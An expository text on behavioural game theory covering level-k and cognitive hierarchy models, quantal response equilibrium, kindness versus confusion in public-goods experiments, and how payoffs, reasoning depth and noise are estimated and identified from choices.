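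Rasooly designed auctions that separate level-k from equilibrium more sharply. In one, every bidder pays her bid whether or not she wins. With two bidders and whole-number bids, raising her bid by 1 gains a level-1 bidder less than 1 on average, so she bids 0. A level-2 bidder then usually bids 1 and a level-3 bidder 2, while equilibrium bids rise to about half of the highest value. Subjects bid far more than levels 1 to 3 predict, and equilibrium predicted their bids better. To fit the bids with level-k, Rasooly had to assume levels of 30 to 35, which were almost unrelated to the levels the same people showed in a simpler game. The result held when he allowed for risk aversion or changed the level-0 rule.

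Level-k is therefore a poor explanation of overbidding in private-value auctions. But risk aversion need not be the whole explanation, because bidders can also misjudge their rivals in ways unrelated to steps of reasoning. Crawford and Iriberri cite an experiment by Dorsey and Razzolini (2003), who replaced the rival with a lottery offering the same chances of winning. People still overbid, but less than in the auction. Beliefs about a rival might explain that difference, but they cannot explain the overbidding that remained in the lottery.

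### Kindness or confusion

In a public-goods game, beliefs about what others will do should matter less. Suppose four people each have 10 dollars and can put any part of it into a common fund, which pays every member 40 cents for each dollar contributed. A contributor loses 60 cents on each dollar whatever the others do, so a selfish player at any level above zero gives nothing. If she puts weight α on each of the other three people's earnings, she gives when α is above 0.5.

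Many subjects, whom economists call conditional cooperators, contribute more when others do. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can explain this. A player who gives a dollar less than everybody else gains 60 cents but ends up a dollar ahead of the others. If b is above 0.6, she prefers to match their contributions.

However, a selfish player who makes mistakes also looks generous, because she can't contribute less than nothing, so her mistakes can only raise her contribution. Under the logit rule with λ = 0.5, a selfish player choosing among whole-dollar contributions gives 2.44 of her 10 dollars on average. An analyst who assumes less noise than this will mistake her errors for kindness.

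Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to separate kindness from confusion by changing how subjects were paid. Some played the ordinary game, while others were paid according to how their earnings ranked within the group. Under the ranking rule, a group cannot gain by cooperating, so contributions probably reflect confusion. Andreoni concluded that about half of all cooperation came from people who knew they would earn more by giving nothing but gave anyway. The ranking rule also changes what people are competing for, so later researchers looked for a cleaner control. In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* (2002), Houser and Kurzban placed each subject in a group with only computers and told them so.

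Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, used the same idea to examine conditional cooperation. Their subjects stated how much they would give for each possible contribution by the rest of the group, which is called the strategy method. When the rest of the group consisted of computers, subjects fell into the same behavioural types as they do with people. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half were conditional cooperators, and these were more likely to misunderstand the game than those who gave nothing. Nobody benefits from a gift to a computer, so neither α nor b can explain why people match a computer's contributions. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin later had 845 participants complete the task with both humans and computers, and their paper's title states their conclusion: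 *The strategy method conflates confusion with conditional cooperation in public goods games*.

Defenders of conditional cooperation can object that this argument assumes subjects misunderstand the payoffs but understand that a computer gains nothing. People may also treat a computer like a partner out of everyday habit, which would be neither a preference about the computer's earnings nor a failure of arithmetic. When experimenters varied the financial incentives, about a quarter of participants matched others only when this raised the group's total earnings, a distinction a confused person would not make.

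Wang and colleagues (2024) responded to the confusion argument by making subjects pass a quiz about the incentives before playing. They reported that only 2.5% to 4% misunderstood the game afterwards. In a published reply, *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that 74% of subjects in one of the two studies still failed the comprehension question from the 2016 experiments. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) added that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer questions, so they could not show that the quiz had reduced confusion.

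Both sides' arguments depend partly on how they measure understanding. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* argues against confusion because only 2.8% of participants reported not fully understanding the task, and contributions were not spread evenly at random. But confused people may not know they are confused, and they need not choose at random. The paper also found that raising the return on contributions did not increase cooperation, which neither explanation easily accounts for. A higher return makes giving cheaper for the giver and more useful to others, so both noisy selfish players and altruists should give more.

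This evidence suggests that some people give out of kindness, but that a person's willingness to match what others give is only a weak sign of it. An analyst should at least subtract what similar people give to computers before estimating α or b, or add a dictator task, in which one person divides money and the other has no choice.

### What players think others want

A player who reasons about others also needs some idea of what they want. The table shows how often a level-2 player in the stag hunt chooses Stag when λ = 1 and level-0 players choose at random. The rows vary her own concern for others, and the columns vary the concern she attributes to her partner.

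| | Thinks the partner is selfish | Thinks the partner has α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Is selfish herself** | 13% | 48% |
| **Has α = 1 herself** | 30% | 95% |

A selfish player with a high opinion of others chooses Stag more often than a generous player with a low opinion of them. If the analyst assumes that everybody thinks others are selfish, the selfish player will look generous.

One simplification is to assume that people expect others to be like themselves. Psychologists have found many instances of this tendency, which they call the false consensus effect. *Knowing Me, Imagining You* (Breitmoser, 2017) applies it to auctions. Each bidder somewhat overestimates the probability that her rival values the item exactly as she does, so she exaggerates how close the competition is. She bids more to beat a rival like herself, even if she is neither risk-averse nor reasoning in levels.

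Breitmoser re-analysed seven auction experiments with a model that did not fix in advance how bidders form beliefs. He argues that earlier studies reached different conclusions largely because they made different assumptions about this. Projecting one's own value onto others predicted bids best, both in the experiments used for fitting and in others. The extra probability bidders gave to rivals sharing their value was around 0.5 and changed little with experience. Once projection was included, risk aversion explained nothing more. If Breitmoser is right, the risk-aversion estimate of r = 0.52 may largely reflect a mistaken belief about what rivals want.

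Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences*, estimate the two things separately instead of assuming a link. Their subjects played a negotiation game on a board of coloured squares, where players needed chips of the right colours to reach a goal. A proposer offered to exchange chips with a responder, who could accept, refuse or take an offer from somebody else. The model describes each offer by how many points it would gain the proposer (S) and the responder (O). The proposer's own payoff is

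U = w_1S + w_2O,

and she thinks that the responder's payoff is

V = v_1O + v_2S.

The w's are her preferences and the v's are her beliefs about the responder's preferences. With the payoff from refusing set to zero, she expects the responder to accept with probability

A = e^V / (e^V + 1 + e^z),

where z is her guess about how attractive the outside offer is. The expected payoff of her offer is U × A, and the logit rule turns these expected payoffs into choice probabilities. As in the ultimatum game, a generous offer can come from real generosity (a high w_2) or from fear of a refusal.

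Ficici and Pfeffer prove that these explanations can be told apart in principle. When an offer is good enough for the responder, acceptance is practically certain, so only the w's affect how the proposer ranks it against other such offers. The analyst can then infer the v's and z from offers less attractive to the responder, which show when the proposer starts to worry about refusal and how quickly that worry grows. The proof covers one type of proposer and assumes that the analyst can observe choices over all possible offers, whereas real games contain only a limited range. The model also has no separate λ, so the size of the w's reflects precision as well as preference, and only their ratio shows how much a proposer cares about the responder.

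The researchers collected 536 proposals from sessions with 69 subjects and compared several versions of the model on proposals they had not used for fitting. A version in which proposers know the responders' true preferences gave each actual proposal about 40% more probability than one in which proposers have no beliefs about the responder. Letting the beliefs be wrong added less than 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). In the fitted model, about a quarter of proposers thought that most responders cared less about their own gains, and more about denying gains to the proposer, than they did. These details come from a single run of the estimation, and the data support them only weakly.

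The version in which proposers think responders share their preferences did worse than a model with no beliefs at all. Breitmoser also rejects full projection and finds only a partial tendency to project, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Ficici and Pfeffer's test was also somewhat harsh on this version, which let each proposer imagine only one type of responder, while the better-fitting versions allowed two.

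The safest course is to estimate people's beliefs about others' preferences where the data allow it, and otherwise to try several assumptions, including that people expect others to be selfish and that they partly project their own preferences onto others. Even Ficici and Pfeffer's model leaves out risk aversion, as they acknowledge. A proposer who dislikes uncertainty may offer more than she needs to so that she can be sure of a deal, and an analyst using their model would attribute this to generosity or to a low opinion of the responder.

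## Estimating payoffs, depth and noise together

After choosing a model of reasoning and a payoff function, an analyst still has to estimate how much players value the outcomes, how many steps they reason and how noisily they choose. In the private-value auction experiments, the experimenter assigned the bidders' values, so analysts only had to estimate the rest. An analyst who wants to infer values has to estimate all three together, because the estimate of each depends on the others. The usual method is maximum likelihood, in which a computer tries many combinations of numbers and keeps the one that makes the observed choices most probable.

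### How a computer scores one set of numbers

For a quantal cognitive hierarchy, each trial takes five steps:

1. Calculate every player's payoff from every outcome, using the trial values.
2. Apply the level-0 rule to get the choice probabilities of level-0 players.
3. Calculate the noisy response of level 1 to level 0, then that of level 2 to the mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on up to the highest level allowed.
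4. Average the choice probabilities of all levels, weighting each level by its share of the population.
5. Find the average probability of each choice that people actually made, take its logarithm, and add up the results.

The total is the log-likelihood, which is never above zero. A higher total means a better fit, so a search routine adjusts the numbers and repeats the steps until it cannot raise the total.

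Suppose 73 of 100 players in a stag hunt choose Stag. Assume that they all have the same α and know this, that level-0 players choose at random, and that nobody reasons beyond level 3. With λ = 1 and τ = 1.12, two trial values of α give the following results.

| | Share of players | Chooses Stag if α = 0 | Chooses Stag if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | 33.5% | 50% | 50% |
| **Level 1** | 37.6% | 27% | 73% |
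| **Level 2** | 21.0% | 18% | 88% |
| **Level 3** | 7.9% | 16% | 92% |
| **All players** | 100% | 32% | 70% |
| **Log-likelihood** | | −93.6 | −58.6 |

The two log-likelihoods differ by 35, so the observed choices are e^35 (more than 10^15) times as probable with α = 1. If λ and τ stay fixed, the search ends at an α of about 1.13, which reproduces the 73% exactly. But if λ and τ can also vary, the search will find many other combinations that predict 73%. Analysts therefore need choices from many games, because combinations that give the same prediction for one game often give different predictions for another.

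Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Behavioral Game Theoretic Models*, took two precautions that apply to any such estimate. They converted all payoffs to cents, because λ depends on the payoff unit, which was worth from 1 to 10 cents in the nine experiments they pooled. They also repeated each search for the best-fitting parameters from 500 random starting points, because a search that only accepts improvements may stop at a local maximum.

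In the same paper, they calculated the probability of each parameter value given the data, rather than only finding the best one. For the cognitive hierarchy without logit errors, more than 99% of the probability lay between τ = 0.51 and τ = 0.59. Their later estimate from ten experiments, 0.70 to 0.76, is above this range. A narrow range shows only that little uncertainty remains if the model is right and other games resemble those in the data.

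### An experiment with a hidden value

Analysts usually cannot check an estimate of what people value, because nobody knows the true values. Chui and colleagues ran an experiment in which they did know them. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with 185 in the main treatment. Participants played 24 symmetric games with three actions per player. Payoffs were random, between 0 and 100 points, and participants' bonuses depended on their points. Each participant played every game once, against the choices of the previous participant. Noti's *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021), by contrast, estimates values from repeated play.

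The researchers then rewrote the payoffs as if participants had been receiving units of some good and a payment in money:

payoff = v·x + p,

where x is the number of units, p is the payment, which can be negative, and v is the value of one unit. With v = 5, an outcome worth 60 points might become 8 units and a payment of 20. Another outcome worth 60 points might become 15 units and a payment of −15. The estimator knows the units, the payments and the participants' choices, but not v or the original points.

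If the estimator tries v = 10, it calculates payoffs of 100 and 135 for these two outcomes, although participants saw the same 60 points for both. A wrong v distorts the payoffs, so the choices no longer look like sensible responses to them. The estimate is the v at which the choices best fit the model's noisy responses. Chui and colleagues used five true values (5, 10, 20, 40 and 80) and split the payoffs at random in 25 ways for each, which gave 125 estimation problems from the same choices.

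### A level-0 rule that helps to estimate values

If level-0 players choose at random, their choices contain no information about v. This wastes a lot of data if many players are at level 0, and Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate that about a third are, even with the uniform rule. The linear4 rule does respond to payoffs, but only in jumps. Suppose action A yields at most 10 units of the good and action B yields a payment of at most 60. The criterion that favours the highest possible payoff selects B when v is below 6 and A when v is above 6. Changing v from 3 to 4 makes no difference to that choice, so it gives a search routine no indication of whether to raise or lower v.

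Chui and colleagues smoothed the rule and called the result quantal-linear4. A logit rule with its own precision, λ_0, turns the actions' scores on each criterion into probabilities. In the example, with λ_0 = 0.05 and only these two actions, the probability of A rises gradually from 38% at v = 5 to 50% at v = 6 and 62% at v = 7. Quantal-linear4 keeps linear4's criteria for the highest payoff, the worst outcome and fairness, but the fourth criterion is now the largest total payoff an action can lead to. Level-0 play is again a weighted average of the four rules and random choice. The search estimates the weights and λ_0 together with v, λ and τ.

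Chui and colleagues also added level-0 players to quantal response equilibrium (QRE). A share β of players follows the level-0 rule, and the rest respond noisily to what all the others actually do. To estimate the equilibrium models, the researchers set players' beliefs to the observed choice frequencies. This shortcut does not work for the hierarchy, because level-2 players respond only to players below them, and nobody knows which of the observed choices those players made. Beliefs in the hierarchy have to be calculated from the model.

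The Nash equilibrium model used logit responses with λ fixed at 100. Without an allowance for error, a single choice that was not a best response would give the whole dataset a probability of zero.

### How well the models recovered the value

The table gives relative errors for the lowest and highest true values of v. An error of 0.06 means the estimates were off by 6% of v on average, and an error of 10.41 means they were off by more than ten times v. For the welfare columns, the researchers fitted each model to half of the games and predicted the participants' average payoff in the other half.

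| Model | Error in v, true v = 5 | Error in v, true v = 80 | Error in welfare, true v = 5 | Error in welfare, true v = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 10.41 | 0.20 | 16.81 | 0.30 |
| **QRE** | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| **QRE with random level-0 players** | 8.27 | 0.10 | 12.96 | 0.15 |
| **Hierarchy with random level-0 players** | 1.93 | 0.08 | 5.86 | 0.11 |
| **Hierarchy with quantal-linear4** | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
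| **QRE with quantal-linear4** | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| **Quantal-linear4 alone** | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Chui and colleagues conclude that the level-0 rule matters more than the choice between a hierarchy and an equilibrium. With quantal-linear4 as the level-0 rule, the hierarchy and the equilibrium do almost equally well. Strategic reasoning still helps, since using quantal-linear4 without it roughly doubles the error in v. The welfare errors follow a similar pattern, because a wrong v misvalues every outcome in which players receive some of the good.

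The enormous errors at v = 5 need a different explanation, though. When the search tries a value v′, it calculates payoffs of

true payoff + (v′ − v)·x.

The researchers drew x from a range that shrinks as v grows, so v·x always lies between 0 and roughly 100. An estimate of v that is 50% too high therefore adds between 0 and about 50 points to each payoff, whether the true v is 5 or 80. Estimating v to within a given percentage should be equally hard in both cases. The choices are also the same in both cases, so the data can hardly be the reason the error of QRE with random level-0 players rises from 0.10 to 8.27.

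The numerical search is a more likely cause. A search that starts far above 5 and gets stuck would produce large relative errors at v = 5 and small ones at v = 80. *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents* (Chui, 2023) reports the same kinds of estimates for three further treatments, which changed the order of the games or how they were selected. At v = 5, the error of QRE with random level-0 players was 14.60 in one of these treatments, but 0.13 and 0.35 in the other two. Searches also failed for the original linear4 rule. On simulated data, they often stopped at values that fitted worse than the true ones, and on the real data they never came within 10% of the true v.

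The comparison at v = 80 therefore better shows how much a payoff-sensitive level-0 rule helps. There it reduces the hierarchy's error from 8% to 5% and QRE's from 10% to 7%. It did not help the hierarchy at v = 5 in the treatment with selected games in random order, where the error was 16% with either level-0 rule. Quantal-linear4 also seems to make the search more reliable, which matters to an analyst who doesn't know the true value. When the researchers resampled their data, the hierarchy came within 10% of the true v 84% of the time with quantal-linear4 and 52% of the time with random level-0 players.

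The estimates of v are more reliable than the estimates of how people reason, so an analyst can get close to the right value without knowing how many people reason strategically. In the two treatments with unselected games taken together, the estimated τ ranged from 0.28 to 0.50 across the five true values, although the choices were identical and only the split between goods and money changed. For QRE with level-0 players, Chui also compared the shortcut with a search that solved for the equilibrium. At v = 5, using the search barely changed the estimate of v, from 4.92 to 4.86, but raised the estimated share of non-strategic players from 53% to 87%.

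### Why the scale needs an anchor

The payments in this experiment allow an estimator to separate v from λ. In the logit rule, payoffs appear only after multiplication by λ, and

λ(v·x + p) = (λv)·x + λ·p.

Choices show how strongly people respond to an extra unit of the good (λv) and to an extra unit of money (λ). Dividing the first by the second gives v. If an extra unit of the good raises the log-odds of an action by 0.25 and an extra unit of money raises them by 0.05, then v = 5.

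Without payments, choices reveal only the product λv. A value of 5 with λ = 0.05 predicts the same behaviour as a value of 50 with λ = 0.005. When Chui and colleagues removed the payments, their best model estimated a true value of 5 at 53.75 on average, and a true value of 20 at 44.38. Plain QRE came closer for true values of 5 and 80, which it estimated at 6.86 and 89.92, but it estimated a true value of 20 at 2.05. Because the choices don't determine v, its closer estimates must be accidents of where the search started and stopped. Plain QRE's confidence intervals were also very narrow, which shows that intervals can be narrow even when the data don't determine the value.

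In the stag hunt, the player's own money is the anchor, because a dollar of it always counts as 1 and α is measured against it. An analyst can estimate α only if the outcomes offer different trade-offs between her money and the other player's.

Where no outcome has a known value, the analyst can only fix the scale by convention. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, work this out for QRE in two-player zero-sum games. They describe payoffs by weights on known features of the outcomes, and noise by a temperature, 1/λ. Multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same positive number leaves the fit unchanged, so the analyst cannot tell a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake.

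They solve this by assuming a length for the weight vector, usually 1. They prove that the data then determine both the weights and the temperature, if the features vary enough in the game and players do not choose purely at random. In a simulation, they assumed lengths between a tenth and ten times the true one. The estimated weights came out too small or too large, but their ratios stayed accurate.

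Choices can thus show that a person cares twice as much about one thing as about another without showing how much she cares about either. This is enough to rank outcomes for her but not to compare her with somebody else, whose weights may look twice as large only because he is twice as careful.

Even with an anchor, noise makes v harder to estimate. Chui derives a limit on the error for a simplified case with known λ and fixed behaviour by the opponent. If two actions give a player amounts of the good that differ by d units on average, the estimate of v is off by at most

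2ε / (λd),

where ε is the largest proportional error in the observed choice frequencies. With λ = 0.05, d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the error can reach 0.8, which is 16% of a true value of 5. Halving λ doubles the limit, and a larger sample lowers it by reducing ε. The formula also implies that actions should differ clearly in how much of the good they provide. In the main treatment, Chui compared the split of payoffs with the largest such difference and the one with the smallest. Depending on the true v, the former gave the more accurate estimate between 62.5% and 88% of the time.

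### Finding each person's level

The five steps above treat every choice as if it came from a newly drawn player. A person may be at level 2 in one game and at level 0 in the next, and the log-likelihood is

Σ_i Σ_g log Σ_k Pr(k) Pr(a_ig | k, v, λ),

where a_ig is the choice of person i in game g, and Pr(k) is the share of players at level k. If people keep the same level throughout, the formula becomes

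Σ_i log Σ_k Pr(k) Π_g Pr(a_ig | k, v, λ).

An analyst can average over the levels in each game and then multiply across games, or multiply the probabilities of all of a person's choices at each level and then average over the levels. Suppose that half of the players are at level 1 and half at level 2, and that in each of ten games level 1 players choose action A 80% of the time and level 2 players choose it 20% of the time. The probability that a person chooses A in all ten games is 0.001 under the first formula and 0.054 under the second, which allows for people who are at level 1 in every game. The second formula requires records of each person's choices, so an analyst who has only the published totals for each game has to use the first.

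Chui and colleagues had such records and tried both formulas on simulated data. The estimates of v were similar, so they reported results from the more numerically stable formula, which they describe as the one that redraws levels in every game. The two formulas printed in their paper appear to be swapped relative to the text, but a footnote in Chui's thesis supports the description by calling the formula they used the pooled approach.

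With stable levels, an analyst can also work out which level a particular person is likely to have. By Bayes' rule, the probability that person i is at level k, given her choices, is

Pr(k) Π_g Pr(a_ig | k, v, λ) / Σ_j Pr(j) Π_g Pr(a_ig | j, v, λ).

The calculation starts from the share of the population that reasons at a given level, then raises or lowers that figure according to how well the level predicts the person's choices.

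The textbook chapter *Application: Level-k models* applies this rule to Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games. It assumes that players make exactly the best guess for their level with some probability and otherwise follow the logit rule. Even one exact guess is strong evidence of a player's level. If players make the exact guess half of the time and otherwise pick at random from 200 numbers, a level-1 player is about 200 times as likely as a level-2 player to make the exact level-1 guess.

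Choices among three actions reveal much less, especially at low precision. Chui used λ = 0.05 in simulations to resemble real data with payoffs between 0 and 100. Suppose that every game has just two actions, and that level-1 players always expect A to be worth 4 points more than B, while level-2 players expect the reverse. With this λ, level 1 chooses A 55% of the time and level 2 chooses it 45% of the time. If both levels are equally common, 24 choices by a typical level-1 player raise the probability that she is at level 1 from 50% to only 62%. With λ = 0.5, the same number of choices would leave practically no doubt about her level.

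Chui and colleagues had hoped to estimate each participant's level. For two of their four treatments, they selected games in which each level's predicted play differed from that of the level below, but this was still infeasible at realistic values of λ. Estimating a separate v for each person would be difficult for the same reason. Each participant made 24 choices, compared with 4,440 for all 185 together, so the sampling error for one person's estimate is about 14 times that of the pooled estimate.

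### From a hidden number to real values

The experiment shows that an estimator can recover a number that researchers have built into the payoffs, which is easier than finding out what people want. Participants saw only their total points, with no mention of units of a good, so v came from how the researchers split the points. Chui and colleagues chose this design because participants might not have believed in an assigned value or might have got the sums wrong. Outside the laboratory, people weigh goods against money themselves, and their errors of judgement would show up in the estimates as differences in value.

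The researchers also knew the correct form of the payoff function. Payoffs were linear in the good, all players had the same v, and both players' points were on the screen. Players didn't have to guess each other's values, a major complication in the negotiation game that Ficici and Pfeffer studied. Chui and colleagues leave values that differ between people to future work. Linear payoffs remain a common assumption in newer methods. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) treats each player's payoff as a weighted sum of known features and estimates the weights. It also assumes equilibrium play.

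The experiment also did not test whether the method can detect concern for others. The model had no α to represent such concern, so if some participants cared about their partners' points, the criteria for fairness and total payoff in quantal-linear4 may have absorbed some of the effect. This might barely affect the estimates of v, but an analyst who wanted to estimate α could not tell whether a fair choice reflected a preference or a level-0 habit. To test whether the method can detect concern for others, an experimenter could pay participants a fixed share of their partners' earnings. That share would be a known minimum concern for others, and the estimated α should rise with it.

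## When different values fit the same choices equally well

If an estimate is wrong because the sample is small or the numerical search stopped too early, more data or a better search would fix it. Neither helps if two sets of values predict exactly the same choices. Economists call a value identified if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. One observed share in the stag hunt did not identify α, and choices without money payments did not identify v separately from λ. Identification can also fail because different levels choose the same action, because people may switch between rules, or because the analyst puts no limits on errors or assumes too little about beliefs.

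### Levels that lead to the same choice

Suppose two players share a pool of 3 books and 2 hats. They make their claims at the same time, and each gets what they claimed only if the pool covers both claims. A level-0 player claims 2 books and 1 hat. The best response is to claim whatever is left, so a level-1 player claims 1 book and 1 hat. A level-2 player expects this and claims 2 books and 1 hat, the same as level 0. In general, the best response to a claim s on a pool q is q − s, and the best response to q − s is s again.

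In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) derive this example from a negotiation game that other researchers had used to measure how deeply language models reason. The game is just as uninformative about values, because anyone who cares at least a little about every item claims everything that is left. A book lover and a hat lover at the same level of reasoning therefore make the same claim.

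Zhang and Sarkar's condition for a usable game is that no two levels up to some maximum K choose the same action:

a_j ≠ a_k for all levels j < k ≤ K,

where a_k is the best response to a_(k−1). A game with n actions can therefore distinguish at most n levels, including level 0. Since each level's action depends only on the action of the level below, the whole sequence repeats itself once an action recurs.

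In Zhang and Sarkar's Ring 11–20 game, five players sit in a ring and choose numbers from 11 to 20. A player earns a bonus of 10 if her number is exactly 3 below her left neighbour's and a bonus of 3 if it is exactly 7 above her right neighbour's. If level 0 chooses 20, levels 1 to 9 choose 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, and level 10 chooses 20 again. Zhang and Sarkar tested language models up to level 10, where the correct answer in this game can't be distinguished from a level-0 choice.

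The condition assumes that the analyst knows the payoffs and the level-0 rule, and that players make no errors. If they make errors, a 19 might come from level 7 or from a careless level-4 player who meant to choose 18. But payoff-sensitive errors can also separate levels with the same best response. In the stag hunt, for example, selfish players at levels 1 and 2 both prefer Hare, but level 2 chooses it more often. Using several games also helps, because levels that coincide in one game may differ in another.

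### Errors that can explain anything

The logit rule is one of many ways to model errors. It is equivalent to adding a random error to each action's expected payoff and choosing the action with the highest total, provided that the errors are independent and follow one particular distribution. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if the analyst does not fix that distribution, QRE can fit any choice frequencies in a single game, as long as players choose every action some of the time. This remains true even if the errors must average zero and either be independent across actions or have the same distribution for every action.

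In the stag hunt, for example, if 73% of players choose Stag and everybody expects this, the advantage of Stag is 2.92(1 + α) − 3. Suppose the error adds 4 dollars to the value of Stag 73% of the time and subtracts 10.81 dollars the rest of the time, which averages to zero. For any α between −1 and 3, the player chooses Stag when the error is positive and Hare when it is negative. The predicted share of Stag choices is 73% for every α in this range, so we cannot infer α from the observed share.

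Haile and colleagues draw the same conclusion about unknown payoffs in general. They add that this hardly matters for experiments on QRE, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. But the experimenter sets only the monetary payoffs, so their argument does not apply when the aim is to find out whether subjects care about each other.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, accept the mathematics and give an example of their own, in which strange enough errors make people choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 2 as often as one likes. In their view, this only shows that some error distributions make no economic sense. They replace the distribution with four conditions on the choices themselves:

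- players choose every action with some positive probability;
- choice probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs;
- an action becomes more likely if its expected payoff rises and the others stay the same;
- players choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

Players in the stag hunt choose Stag more often than Hare, so the last condition alone implies that Stag has the higher expected payoff. This requires 2.92(1 + α) to exceed 3, so α must exceed about 0.03 and the players cannot be selfish. The conclusion holds for any λ and does not require logit errors, but it depends on QRE's assumption that players' beliefs are correct.

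Comparing games allows stronger tests if the distribution of errors stays the same when payoffs change, as Haile and colleagues assume. Under this assumption, if the expected advantage of Stag grows from one game to the next, the share of players choosing Stag cannot fall. Haile and colleagues prove a similar result for games with more actions. They also point out that, for models with explicit errors, Goeree and colleagues' results about changes across games tacitly rely on the same assumption. The assumption may well be false, since people might make larger errors when more money is at stake. Haile and colleagues cite studies in which a single error distribution did not fit several games.

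More recent work is more encouraging. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that choices across a series of games are enough to identify both the payoff function and the error distribution, and to test QRE itself. In their matching pennies experiment, they strongly rejected logit errors. Once they allowed flexible payoffs and errors that differed between people, they could not reject QRE for 70% of participants. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019), an earlier test of the same kind, rejected QRE for all subjects pooled, but could not reject it for over half of them individually.

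These results make it hard to defend logit errors as more than a convenience. They are weaker evidence for QRE, because a flexible model is hard to reject with one person's choices. The identification result also assumes QRE, so analysts cannot rely on it when they study first encounters, in which beliefs are often wrong.

### One person with several rules

Even if the analyst knows the payoffs, choices may not reveal how people reason. Suppose half of the choices in a game match equilibrium and half match level 1. Half of the people might always follow equilibrium and the other half level 1, or everyone might switch between the two rules at random. The analyst cannot distinguish these cases from one game, but can do so by observing the same people in a second game. Individuals would change rules between games only if they switch at random.

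*An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games* (Kline, 2018) shows that some mixtures remain indistinguishable after two games. In Kline's example, each population consists of two groups, and everyone chooses afresh between equilibrium and level 1 in each game.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| **First group** | 16% of people, who use equilibrium 65% of the time | 30% of people, who use equilibrium 30% of the time |
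| **Second group** | 84% of people, who use equilibrium 40% of the time | 70% of people, who use equilibrium 50% of the time |
| **Equilibrium in both of two games** | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| **One rule in each game** | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| **Level 1 in both games** | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| **Equilibrium in all of three games** | 9.8% | 9.6% |

A third game separates the two populations in principle, but the difference is so small that detecting it with any confidence would take more than 10,000 people. Kline proves that 2R − 1 games are enough to identify a population with up to R types of people, provided the rules predict clearly different actions in each game. A type is defined by how often it uses each rule. Three games are therefore enough for two types, and nine are enough for five.

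Kline applied his model to Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data from 88 subjects and 16 guessing games. He assumed people could switch between rules, and could also eliminate senseless guesses and pick at random from the rest. Five types gave the best balance between fit and simplicity.

| Share of people | Level 1 | Level 2 | Random guess from the full range | Random guess after one round of elimination | Equilibrium |
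|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **44%** | 10% | 4% | 49% | 31% | 7% |
| **20%** | 70% | 0% | 15% | 11% | 4% |
| **15%** | 19% | 42% | 11% | 24% | 4% |
| **15%** | 6% | 4% | 4% | 40% | 45% |
| **6%** | 8% | 90% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Averaged over all types, about 27% of guesses are random picks from the full range and another 26% are random picks after one round of elimination. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had concluded from the same data that nobody was at level 0 and that hardly anyone eliminated guesses. But they assigned each person a single rule, and they expected people who eliminated guesses to then make one calculated guess.

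The two analyses agree better about the subjects whose guesses followed a clear pattern. Kline estimates that one type of subject uses level 2 in only 42% of games. By chance, about 54% of subjects of this type would match level 2 in at least seven of the 16 games, enough for Costa-Gomes and Crawford to have counted them as level-2 players. Someone who looks like a level-2 player may reason that way less than half the time.

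Kline warns that apparent switching could also come from learning or from differences in difficulty between games. Learning is unlikely in this experiment, but differences in difficulty could have contributed.

He also explains why an analyst cannot use data to choose among all conceivable rules. For any set of observed choices, infinitely many rules fit the games people have played but differ in what they predict for other games. To tell these rules apart, the analyst would have to watch people play every possible game. The analyst therefore has to decide which rules to consider and use the data to choose among those.

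### What remains under weaker assumptions

An analyst who distrusts every specific rule can assume only that people respond sensibly to some belief. *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games* (Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer, 2008) studies how much we can learn about payoffs from that assumption. In one example, two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm earns t if it enters alone, t − c if the other firm enters too, and nothing if it stays out. Each firm knows its own t but not the other's.

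Suppose, for example, that t is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that 40% of firms enter, and that the analyst wants to know c, the cost of competition. A firm is first-order rational if its decision is best under at least one belief about the other firm. Such a firm must enter if t is above c, because it would profit even against a competitor, and must stay out if t is below 0. If t is between 0 and c, either decision can be right, depending on the firm's belief. Since only 40% of firms enter, at most 40% can have t above c, so c is at least 0.25. There is no upper limit on c, because a very large c puts almost every firm with a positive t in the range where either decision can be right.

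A second-order rational firm also believes that the other firm is first-order rational, and so expects it to enter no more than half of the time. Each further order restricts beliefs in the same way. (Unlike the levels of a level-k model, these orders do not assume any particular starting point.)

| Assumption about the firms | Values of c that fit an entry rate of 40% |
|---|---|
| **First-order rational** | 0.25 or more |
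| **Second-order rational** | 0.51 or more |
| **Third-order rational** | 0.58 to 0.70, or 2.59 or more |
| **In equilibrium** | 0.63 |

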